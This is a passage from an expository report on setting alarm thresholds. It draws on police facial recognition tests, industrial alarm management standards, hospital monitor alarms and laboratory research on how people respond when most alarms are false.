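The area under the ROC curve doesn't show the alarm load because it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. If the grid company scores 100,000 events a day and its staff can check 100 alarms, it can use only false alarm rates up to about 0.1%, a thousandth of the curve's width. Two detectors can both have an area of 92% and catch very different shares of attacks in that range. If harmless and attack scores have equal spread and d′ is 2, the company catches 14% of attacks at a 0.1% false alarm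 rate. If attack scores average 4.5 harmless standard deviations above the harmless mean and spread three times as widely as harmless scores, it catches 68%. The second detector gives some attacks very high scores and others scores similar to those of harmless events, which suits a company that can check only a few alarms.

P-WIN's results come from one hospital's past records. The model uses drug orders, so its predictions may partly reflect concerns doctors already had. Mehta and colleagues plan a silent trial next.

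### Police facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. It scores how alike two faces are, and an alarm leads officers to look at the person and perhaps stop them. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use NeoFace, software from the Japanese company NEC, with a default threshold of 0.60.

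*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the main evidence for that threshold, a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. About 400 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. NPL replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, about 20 times the largest watchlist in use, to produce enough false alarms to count. It then scaled the false alarm rates down to a watchlist of 10,000. The daily counts below apply those rates to a crowd of 35,000, the size of one Oxford Street deployment.

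| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate, 10,000 photographs | False alarms a day, crowd of 35,000 | Volunteers wrongly matched in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 0.065% | 23 | 22 Black, 8 Asian, 3 white |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.027% | 9 | 11 Black, 4 Asian |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.014% | 5 | 4 Black, 2 Asian |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 0.004% | 1 or fewer | 1 Black |
| 0.64 | 79% | under 0.004% | 1 or fewer | none |

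Adjusting the face-detection settings raised the hit rate at a threshold of 0.60 to 89% and the false alarm rate to about 1 in 6,000. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above because false alarms disproportionately affected Black people at lower thresholds.

At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes Pete Fussey, a professor who co-wrote an earlier review of the Met's trials, as objecting that this finding rests on "just seven false matches". All seven people wrongly matched at 0.60 with the adjusted settings were Black or Asian, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks past the cameras. If the software were equally likely to mistake anyone, that would happen about 1.5% of the time. This calculation overstates the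 evidence because it was chosen after seeing the result. The laboratory's criterion has the opposite weakness, because it treats a system as fair when differences are not statistically significant, and a test with few false alarms can rarely find a significant difference.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge objected that the test came after many deployments. The Met's ten trials from 2016 to 2019 used a threshold of 0.55, at which the laboratory's results suggest more errors for Black people. Those trials ran on older software, so the laboratory's results apply to them only approximately.

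The Met's own counts come from a far larger crowd. Between September 2024 and September 2025 its deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). For the same period, the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports more than three million faces scanned and a false alarm rate of 0.0003%, with eight of the ten false alarms involving Black people. The Met's 2026 statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alarms among more than three million faces "last year". At the NPL's false alarm rate for a threshold of 0.60, there would have been about 500. A higher threshold, smaller watchlists or the way officers decide that an alarm was false could explain part of the gap.

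The Met said the racial imbalance was not statistically significant because the sample was very small. But if Black people made up a fifth of those scanned, they would account for eight or more of ten false matches by chance only about once in 13,000 times. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if they made up about half the crowd. The software may not be the whole cause, since a watchlist with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match, but the effect on them is the same.

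A low error rate per face scanned does not imply high precision. Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* describes six early Met trials in which four of every five matches were wrong. The force quoted an error rate of 0.1% because it divided errors by all the faces scanned. Street counts also can't give a hit rate, because misses go unseen.

Essex Police use different software, Corsight's Apollo 4, which scores faces on another scale. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from the test of NEC's software. The National Physical Laboratory later ran Apollo 4 on its 2022 footage. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that a threshold of 55 gave a hit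 rate of 89% and, with a watchlist of 18,000, one false alarm per 5,700 people. When University of Cambridge researchers tested the software in Essex with paid actors at the same threshold, it recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist.

Local conditions could account for much of that gap. In Mansfield's test, the hit rate fell from 91% to 85% when more than 70 people a minute walked towards the camera. On the busiest day it was 77% for people under 170 cm, whose faces others can block, and 91% for taller people. In both Essex tests, the software recognised Black men more often than any other group, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant.

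Essex paused its deployments while it considered the results, then kept the threshold at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the Police Chief Scientific Adviser advised against going above 55, or below 50 except in exceptional need. Lowering the threshold to 51 would have raised identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which the adviser did not think worthwhile. These percentages are easier to judge as counts. On 353,000 faces, 0.23% is about 800 extra false alarms, or a tenth of that if the figure refers to the laboratory's 180,000-photograph watchlist. The College of Policing's suggested limit, under one false alarm per 1,000 people, would allow almost 35 a day in a crowd of 35,000.

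Results also vary widely from place to place. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats a company announcement that Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces after resuming deployments in April 2026 and made 57 arrests with no false matches. At London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026 with only one alarm, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, but had not led directly to any arrests. The trial had an excellent false alarm rate, at one in half a million faces, but found almost nobody.

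Alarm rates can vary even at one location. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists a city-centre deployment on 29 December 2025 that raised 11 alarms from 34,400 faces. Another deployment a week later, with a watchlist of similar size, raised 8 from 7,397, more than three times the rate.

### Running the test

An agency should fix the threshold before the test begins, because a threshold chosen on the test data fits chance features of those data. On average, a threshold set just low enough to catch k of n past threats will catch k/(n + 1) of future threats of the same kind. If the grid company has records of ten past attacks and sets its threshold just low enough to catch nine, it will on average catch only 9/11, or 82%, of new ones. Wong and colleagues chose each site's threshold from the same patients they reported on, so their 60% is useful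 for comparing sites, but next year's hit rate may differ.

The company should test the threshold on data from a later period than the data used to choose it. If it splits its records at random, events from one attack can land in both sets, and the test will overstate how well the detector recognises new attacks. Mehta and colleagues avoided this by testing on later years and excluding hospital stays that had begun in the training period. In security, the test should also include types of attack that the developers withheld from training. The result will still go out of date as the site and its attackers change.

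The last stage before going live is *silent running*, in which the detector scores live events and logs its alarms but nobody sees them. This reveals missing data and delays that a replay can hide, and it keeps the alarms from influencing the outcomes used to judge them. At the four health systems the alarms were live, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm could have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that are part of the definition of sepsis, making the alarm look correct. They would have preferred to test the old and new models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for care. An agency can face the same problem if a silent alarm points to a real attack. It could keep the existing system live and have a separate reviewer look at the silent alarms, with authority to step in.

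The company also needs to look for attacks that raised no alarm. When only one in two million of the events that raised no alarm is an attack, random checks are very unlikely to find one, so reviewers should concentrate on events that scored just below the threshold.

The test will probably include few real threats, so the company should report a range for the hit rate as well as a single figure. If the detector catches 90 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true hit rates compatible with that result, runs from 82% to 95%. If it catches 9 of 10, the interval runs from 56% to more than 99%. At the Illinois centre, where network alarms could have revealed 7 of 11 successful attacks, it runs from 31% to 89%. Estimating a hit rate of about 90% to within ten points requires roughly 35 attacks, which would take almost 13 years to collect at that centre's pace.

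When a site has too few real threats to test a detector, testers can stage them by having actors walk past a camera or by replaying attacks. Teuwen and colleagues added ten replayed attacks to their data. Ten is too few to prove much, because a detector that catches all ten could still have a true hit rate as low as 69%. Staged threats are also limited to what the testers thought of, and a real attacker may try something else.

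Measuring the alarm load is much easier because it needs no real threats. Running the detector silently on the grid company's network for a few weeks would produce millions of scores for harmless events. That is enough to set a threshold that meets an alarm budget and to see how the load varies between quiet and busy days.

If a test produces no false alarms in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The NPL recorded no false alarms at a threshold of 0.64 in 4,000 walks past the cameras, so the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,300 on its huge watchlist or, after scaling, about 1 in 24,000 on a watchlist of 10,000. But only about 400 people made those walks, and at a threshold of 0.62 a single volunteer caused both false alarms. If some faces are especially prone to false matches, the number of people tested matters more than the number of walks, and the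 test sets a much weaker limit on the rate for any one ethnic group, since each had only about 100 to 170 volunteers.

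## Cutting repeated and useless alarms without moving the threshold

A single event can raise many alarms. The break-in at the Illinois centre set off about 1,100, nearly all for one server, and a patient whose sepsis score stays above the threshold for two hours sets off eight. Raising the threshold would remove some of these repeats, but it would also miss weaker threats. Control engineers have methods that leave the threshold alone and change when a crossing counts as a new alarm, but each can hide or delay an alarm that the operator needs.

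### Four alarms from one tank

Suppose a refinery tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and a sensor reads the level every ten seconds. Sloshing makes the readings vary by a percentage point or two. The tank really is filling from 80 seconds on.

| Seconds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (%) | 78 | 81 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 85 |

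The system raises an alarm each time the reading rises from below 80 to 80 or higher, so one tank produces four alarms, at 10, 30, 50 and 80 seconds. A detector can also raise repeated alarms when its score hovers near the threshold, for example if the grid company's detector rescores a login session every minute. Engineers call an alarm that keeps switching on and off a *chattering alarm*, and one that appears briefly without repeating a *fleeting alarm*. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, attributes both to faulty hardware or to missing deadbands and delays.

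A *deadband* is the gap between the level that sets off an alarm and the lower level that resets it. With a two-point deadband, the tank alarm comes on at 80 and stays on until the level falls below 78. An *on-delay* holds back the alarm until the readings have stayed at or above the threshold for a set time. A *silent period* blocks repeats for a set time after an alarm.

| Setting | Alarms (seconds from the start) |
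|---|---|
| Threshold of 80 and nothing else | 10, 30, 50, 80 |
| Two-point deadband | 10 |
| 20-second on-delay | 100 |
| 60-second silent period | 10, 80 |
| Threshold raised to 83 | 100 |

On these readings, the on-delay and the higher threshold give the same result. But if the level rose to 82 and stayed there, the on-delay would raise an alarm after 20 seconds, and the higher threshold never would.

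The deadband does not delay the first alarm, but it can keep a later one from sounding. The level never drops below 78, so the alarm stays on and does not sound again for the real rise at 80 seconds. An operator who checked the tank at 10 seconds, saw a ripple and moved on would hear nothing more. A wide deadband also leaves alarms on the operator's list after the problem has passed.

The on-delay removes fleeting alarms as well as chattering ones, and it can be very effective against random noise. If a system takes a reading every ten seconds and noise pushes 1% of readings over the threshold, it raises about 86 false alarms a day. Waiting for three high readings in a row cuts this to about one every four months, provided the noise in each reading is independent. Noise in real sensors often lasts longer than one reading, so the reduction is usually smaller.

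The delay also postpones alarms for real events. In the example, the alarm came 20 seconds after the tank began to fill. That was 90 seconds after the first high reading, because every dip restarted the count. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast a fault can develop. Suppose automatic protection shuts the plant down at 95%. If the level rises one point every ten seconds, the operator has 150 seconds to respond, and a 20-second delay leaves 130. If the level rises one point a second, the plant shuts down five seconds before the alarm would have sounded. Engineers can recover the time by lowering the threshold, but this brings back some of the alarms that the delay removed.

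*Basic alarm design* (2024), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, covers how to choose deadbands and delay times. It cautions that following its guidance does not guarantee a plant will avoid alarm problems.

### Silence, grouping and suppression

A silent period is risky when the first alarm is weaker evidence than the ones that follow, as in the Boston sepsis data, where early false alarms silenced later correct ones. On a network, if any alarm about a server blocked further alarms about it for an hour, an attacker could set one off with a harmless-looking scan and then attack the server during that hour without triggering another. The grid company could reduce this risk by silencing only repeats of the same rule on the same machine, allowing a new alarm if the score rises much higher, and checking the score again when the silence ends.

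Grouping combines alarms with the same cause into one. The 1,100 alarms at the Illinois centre could have reached an analyst as a single case about one server, with the malicious download listed inside it. Unlike silencing, grouping keeps every alarm on record. But the cause is hard to know, so software usually relies on a stand-in, such as "same machine, same hour". If a routine backup and an attack happen on one server in the same hour, the analyst may close the attack along with the backup.

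Suppression by plant state removes alarms that are normal consequences of something the operators already know. When they stop a pump for maintenance, low flow and low pressure follow, and the system can hold back those alarms until the pump restarts. For this to work, the system must have the correct state of the plant. If it records a running pump as stopped, it will hide a real loss of flow.

Operators can also silence an alarm, which engineers call *shelving*. The IChemE Safety Centre describes shelving as temporary, for example with a time limit after which the alarm returns, and lists the number of shelved alarms among the measures a plant should track. By contrast, a mistaken permanent exclusion in a security rule can last for years.

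### The Milford Haven explosion

The explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery on 24 July 1994 led regulators to address alarm overload. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and flammable liquid kept entering a vessel that could not drain. An alarm suppression rule that depended on that valve's position would have used the same wrong information.

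Operators had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the blast. In the last 11 minutes there were 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. In a later experiment, experienced operators needed 19 seconds per alarm under a much lighter load. At that speed, two people would have taken about 44 minutes to deal with the 275 alarms.

Besides the alarms, HSE blamed screens that gave no overview of the process, inadequate maintenance, and changes the company had made to the plant without assessing the consequences. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. HSE's investigators recommended that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. According to Human Factors 101, the accident made HSE more critical of alarm systems and led to its guidance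 on them.

A gas plant in Australia had a similar accident in 1998. *Alarm handling*, an HPOG briefing note for the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant's operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, and that one incident produced 8,500. Spread evenly, 300 to 400 a day is only two or three every ten minutes, which is close to what the industry now considers manageable. The daily average alone therefore cannot explain why operators ignored the alarms. They had probably learned that most needed no response.

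### Reviewing every alarm

Three documents set out how the process industries should manage alarms. EEMUA, a British association whose members own and run industrial plants, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The latest edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) published the second edition of the international standard, IEC 62682.

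ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. This excludes routine notices, messages meant for a maintenance engineer rather than the operator, and abnormal readings that need no response. Such readings belong in a log. The definition would also exclude many of the benign triggers in security operations centres, because they require no timely response from an analyst.

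Engineers call the review of each alarm against the definition *rationalisation*. A team that includes operators examines each existing or proposed alarm, decides whether to keep it and records why. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the purpose is trust, because operators must believe that every alarm is valid and requires a response. HPOG suggests asking whether an alarm exists only to prompt an action that the plant should carry out automatically.

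A full review takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre accepts a quicker start at existing plants. Staff first fix the "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, then review the whole list if the figures remain poor. The guidance also recommends replaying the past month or year of alarms with the proposed changes applied, to see how many alarms they would have removed. A careful team would also count the real faults for which a removed alarm gave the only or earliest warning.

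The IChemE Safety Centre combines the benchmarks in these documents as follows. They apply to one operator's console in a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for about a day | under 5 | more than 20 |
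| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | under 1% | over 5% |

An *alarm flood* is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. It begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The gap between these limits is a deadband, which keeps a rate hovering around ten from being counted as many short floods.

### How well founded are the benchmarks?

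The alarm-rate targets came more from experience and agreement than from experiments. David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in operators' work, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's targets generally rested on consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. Emerson, which makes control systems, also says in *Alarm management by numbers* that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees.

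Strobhar's consortium of oil companies and equipment makers paid Louisiana State University to test how the rate of alarms affects how fast people respond. More than 30 students learned to run a pipeline simulator and then dealt with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally fast at every rate up to 10 and significantly more slowly at 20.

Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then worked for an hour at each of several higher rates. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that they spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at 15 alarms in ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at 30. At 30 they fell behind, because that many alarms at 26 seconds each take about 13 minutes. They kept up with the more urgent alarms by spending less time on the rest. At 20 alarms in ten minutes they were about twice as fast as the students, but at 10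 there was little difference.

These results support the flood limit reasonably well. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), a peer-reviewed account of the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm a minute, which matches the limit of ten in ten minutes. Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who led the research, call the standards' targets conservative and think experienced operators could probably handle more.

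The experiments provide less evidence about the long-run target of one alarm in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre bases that figure on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The simulator experiments measured how quickly participants with no other work dealt with each alarm. A controller who must also plan a shutdown, talk to field staff and write reports has less time for each alarm, and Strobhar and Harvey say that alarm rates mean little unless the rest of the workload is known.

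Many plants do not meet the targets. Chemical Processing cites a survey of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms in ten minutes in normal running, with half of them below 1.8. An HSE study found an average of five, with monthly peaks typically between 31 and 50. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* also found that operators' actual workloads differed from the standards. None of these comparisons shows how many faults operators missed at each alarm rate, which a plant would need to know to set its own limit. Until that evidence exists, the benchmarks are most useful as a sign that something needs attention.

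### Fewer alarms, and what they leave out

A lower alarm rate is only an intermediate goal. The plant wants operators to notice and correct more faults.

Stanton, Harrison and colleagues reviewed published results in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* and concluded that efforts to reduce alarms had been less successful than people expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. An alarm that needs no action may still tell a controller that a tank has finished filling or that a pump has started. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* reports that plants struggle to meet EEMUA's recommendations, which can mean removing nine alarms in ten, while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. This favours moving alarms that need no action to a log or status display, where operators can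 still look them up, instead of deleting them.

Fixing the worst alarms also does little for floods. A chattering sensor can cause most of the alarms on a quiet day, but in a flood hundreds of different alarms may all be true. When a compressor stops, flows fall, pressures shift and temperatures drift across the plant, and each change crosses its own threshold. Deadbands and delays cannot remove these alarms because the readings have moved past their thresholds and will stay there. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators have little need of alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when operators need them most. A plant can therefore meet its target for average daily alarms and still have an alarm system that fails in an emergency.

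The useful remedies for an alarm flood are to group alarms by cause, suppress them by plant state, and improve the displays. Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, found that flooding remained a significant problem despite efforts to improve alarm systems, and that the usual summary lists did not fully support operators during an upset. Changing the order of the list may not be enough. Students at Louisiana State performed about 40% better at the highest alarm rate when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of by time, but Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, found no statistically significant difference among professionals.

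### The same remedies on hospital wards

Hospital staff can adjust a monitor's limits to suit the patient, which moves the threshold, but only for that bed. Someone with chronic lung disease may normally have a blood oxygen level of 89%, so a monitor with a default limit of 90% would sound all day without giving the nurse new information. A lower limit removes those alarms, but the warning comes later if the patient gets worse. Staff also have to remember to restore the default for the next patient.

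*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested adjusted settings in a simulator with 30 nurses and nursing assistants. Half of them faced 18 alarms at the default settings. The other half faced 11, because their settings were adjusted to the patient's condition. The group with adjusted settings dealt with 87% of its alarms, compared with 69% in the default group, and wrongly handled 2.6% of those it dealt with, compared with 9.5%. It also rated its workload as lower.

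The improvement may be smaller than it looks. All seven removed alarms needed no action, and both groups faced the same eight that did. With the default settings, ten of the 18 alarms needed no action, and participants left about six of the 18 unanswered. They may have answered every alarm that needed action and sensibly ignored some of the others. It is impossible to tell from the published percentages, which do not separate the two kinds of alarm.

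Nurses must also be able to change the settings. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive-care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on the type of monitor they used at work. On 38 of the tasks, at least one nurse gave up or made a mistake. Most could change an ordinary blood-pressure limit, but only half could set the lower limit for mean blood pressure to a given value, and 16 could turn off the alarms for irregular heart rhythms. If a hospital relies on nurses to fit limits to each patient, many monitors may stay at their defaults.

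An on-delay suits oxygen alarms because many dips last only seconds, but a fixed delay treats slight and deep dips alike. Nellcor, a maker of oxygen monitors, offers a feature that multiplies the depth of a dip below the limit by its duration and sounds the alarm when the product reaches a chosen setting. With a limit of 90% and a setting of 50, a level of 88% triggers the alarm after 25 seconds, because two points times 25 seconds is 50. A level of 80% triggers it after five seconds, so the delay is shorter when the patient is in more danger. Repeated brief dips might never reach 50, so the design also needs a rule for them.

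Movement and loose sensors cause other false alarms. *Reducing alarm fatigue* (Hussain, Dewey and Weibel, 2017) describes an agitated patient in 2010 who kept pulling the oxygen sensor off a finger, which triggered an alarm each time. Staff stopped paying attention. When the patient's breathing and oxygen level actually deteriorated, no one responded to an hour of alarms, and the patient suffered severe brain damage. Suppression by state might have helped if the monitor had detected the missing sensor and shown a separate notice. Staff would still have had to act on that notice, because a patient without a sensor is unmonitored.

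Hussain and colleagues also report that a 2010 project by Graham and Cvach trained nurses in good practice and cut critical monitor alarms in an intensive care unit by 43%. They add that such training is expensive and that hospital staff rarely get enough of it. The 43% reduction in alarms does not show whether patients did better. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) that nobody knows whether removing non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue or improves staff responses.

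Part of the problem is that hospitals rarely record which alarms needed action. In studies of intensive care, fewer than 23% did. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Klopfenstein and colleagues had 13.5 million intensive-care alarms, too many to label by hand. They wrote rules that count an alarm as actionable if the patient's records show a change in breathing support or medication soon after it.

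Labels of this kind could show which alarms a delay would have removed and which of those mattered. But they record what staff did, which is not always what the patient needed. If a nurse missed an alarm during a real emergency, the rules would label it non-actionable, and a model trained on such labels could learn to silence similar alarms. The rules also leave out useful responses such as repositioning a patient, because staff often do not record them promptly. Before a hospital uses the labels to remove alarms, clinicians should review a sample of those marked non-actionable, starting with patients who deteriorated soon afterwards.

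## How people respond when most alarms are false

People who receive mostly false alarms usually still answer some, while putting off or ignoring others. Their response depends on how often the alarms have been right, how easy an alarm is to check, and how much other work is waiting. The best-controlled evidence comes from laboratory studies of students. Studies of nurses, pipeline controllers and airport screeners are closer to real work but harder to interpret.

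### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer drew the distinction between compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting silence) in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. With the cargo scanner in the first section, only 15% of alarms are real but 99.9% of silences are correct. A handler who knew both figures would not rush to answer an alarm and would readily load every silent box.

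Lowering the threshold is thought to weaken compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), because more alarms are false, and to strengthen reliance (trusting silence), because fewer threats are missed. Experiments disagree about how separate these two responses are. In 2006 Dixon and Wickens had pilots and students fly a simulated drone with an aid that raised alarms about faults. One version erred mainly by false alarms, with a hit rate of 94% and a precision of 67%, and another erred mainly by misses, with a hit rate of 67% and a precision of 94%. Both were right about 64% of events. In *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues compared the results with unaided performance. People did worse with either version, by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, although only two of the four differences were statistically significant.

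A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students in a simulated aircraft a fault-detection aid that was right 60% of the time. When all its errors were false alarms, it caught every fault but also sounded for 80% of harmless events, and the students did more than two standard deviations worse than with no aid. When all its errors were misses, it caught only 20% of faults, yet the students did not do significantly worse than with no aid. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite this experiment as evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance. An operator who stops trusting the alarms may also start checking the raw readings when no alarm is sounding.

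Outside the laboratory, misses may do less to weaken reliance, because operators never learn of many of them.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People respond less to an alarm when earlier ones were false, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied it with volunteers who were waiting for an electric shock and received three warnings, A, B and C, over the three minutes before it. When the experimenters called off the shock and later repeated the warnings, the volunteers showed less fear the second time. In some versions, they could protect themselves at any moment before the shock. Most of those who did so acted as soon as warning A appeared, and Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and protective behaviour were related. If operators also decide at the first signal, past false alarms will weaken their response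 before stronger evidence arrives.

People who have lost their fear of an alarm may still act on it, and later researchers measured their responses directly. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) interrupted 138 students with alarms while they worked on computer tasks. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% answered nearly all of them or nearly none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed response rates only modestly.

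Probability matching, or answering alarms at the rate they turn out to be real, is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a real alarm from a false one. If 25% are real, someone who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time and catches only a quarter of the threats. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every threat. Answering them all is better if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring them all is better if it is less than three times as bad, and answering only some is never better than both.

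People also respond more slowly when a smaller share of alarms is true. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowly when 25% were.

### When operators can check an alarm

The students who matched probabilities had to guess, but many operators can check a waveform, a log or a camera before deciding. Manzey and colleagues tested how much being able to check matters in four experiments with 256 participants, mostly in their twenties, at the Technical University of Berlin. Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant while also having to calculate and order supplies. A container of product arrived about every ten seconds, a red light marked those the detector classified as faulty, and the participant had five seconds to respond.

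The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied its precision from 10% to 90% by changing the share of containers that were faulty from about 5% to about 82%. Participants practised with feedback and then saw a table of how often the detector was right and wrong, so they knew how likely an alarm was to be correct.

| Experiment | Participants | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response when 90% of alarms were false |
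|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | no check possible | one | ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | about 8 seconds | one | check it |
| 3 | 60 | about 14 seconds | one | check it |
| 4 | 60 | about 8 seconds | two | ignore it |

People who cannot check whether an alarm is real respond in different ways. In the groups where at least half the alarms were false, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some tended to answer a larger share of alarms than the share that were real, such as 66% when half were real. When 70% or 90% of alarms were real, 16 of 21 participants answered almost every one.

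When people could check the alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 participants in the two groups with the lowest precision, only two ignored more than half of the alarms. These groups also made better decisions than the groups with more trustworthy alarms. At a precision of 10%, participants were right about 98% of alarms, compared with 82% at a precision of 70%, where people more often obeyed without looking. But checking took time. In the three groups with a precision of 50% or less, participants placed 19% fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

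Nearly doubling the time needed for a check had little effect on how often participants checked alarms, but adding a second background task had a much larger effect. With the second task, participants ignored most alarms at a precision of 10%, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. They still checked most alarms at 30% and 50%.

The participants also tried harder to avoid misses than the bonus scheme gave them reason to. An alarm that is 10% likely to be real leaves as much doubt as one that is 90% likely, and the scheme penalised ignoring a real alarm and obeying a false one equally, but participants tended to check the first and obey the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made a miss seem worse, or that people feel better about an error they make by following a system than by ignoring it.

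Participants' reliance on silences fell more easily than their compliance with alarms. In the second experiment, when the share of silences that were correct dropped from 98% to 93%, participants went from checking none of them to checking about 40%. With the extra task, they checked only about 9%. The experiments showed no sign that false alarms affected reliance or that misses affected compliance, but they were not designed to detect this.

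The scored trials took each participant less than half an hour, and 10% of the alarms were real, which is high by security standards. The results show that a quick check can prevent people from ignoring alarms when they have time to do it, but it's unclear whether this would hold over six months of night shifts with one real alarm in a thousand.

### Is there a minimum level of reliability?

Designers often say that an automated aid does more harm than good if its *reliability*, the share of all events it classifies correctly, is below about 70%. Wickens and Dixon derived this figure in 2007 from 16 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each of 35 comparisons 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating score to reliability, which crossed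 zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 studies, using effect sizes instead of scores. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both were the Dixon and Wickens experiments described above. Without those two, Rein and colleagues would have had no crossing point to estimate.

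The bigger problem for threat detectors is that reliability is just accuracy, which makes any detector look better than it is when threats are rare. The cargo scanner has a reliability of 95%, although 85% of its alarms are false. Rein and colleagues found a similar problem with software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft will pass too close. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted all the pairs of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, and well below 65% if they counted none of them. A manager who knows only that a detector is "over 70% reliable" therefore knows almost nothing about how often its alarms are false.

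A minimum precision would be more useful, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. In one of the studies they reviewed, 77% of alarms were false, yet students searching a display did at least one standard deviation better with the aid. Volunteers screening luggage also improved with an aid whose alarms were wrong slightly more than half the time. People in both studies had no other tasks, while those in the two studies that found harm were doing several at once, which is consistent with Manzey's fourth experiment.

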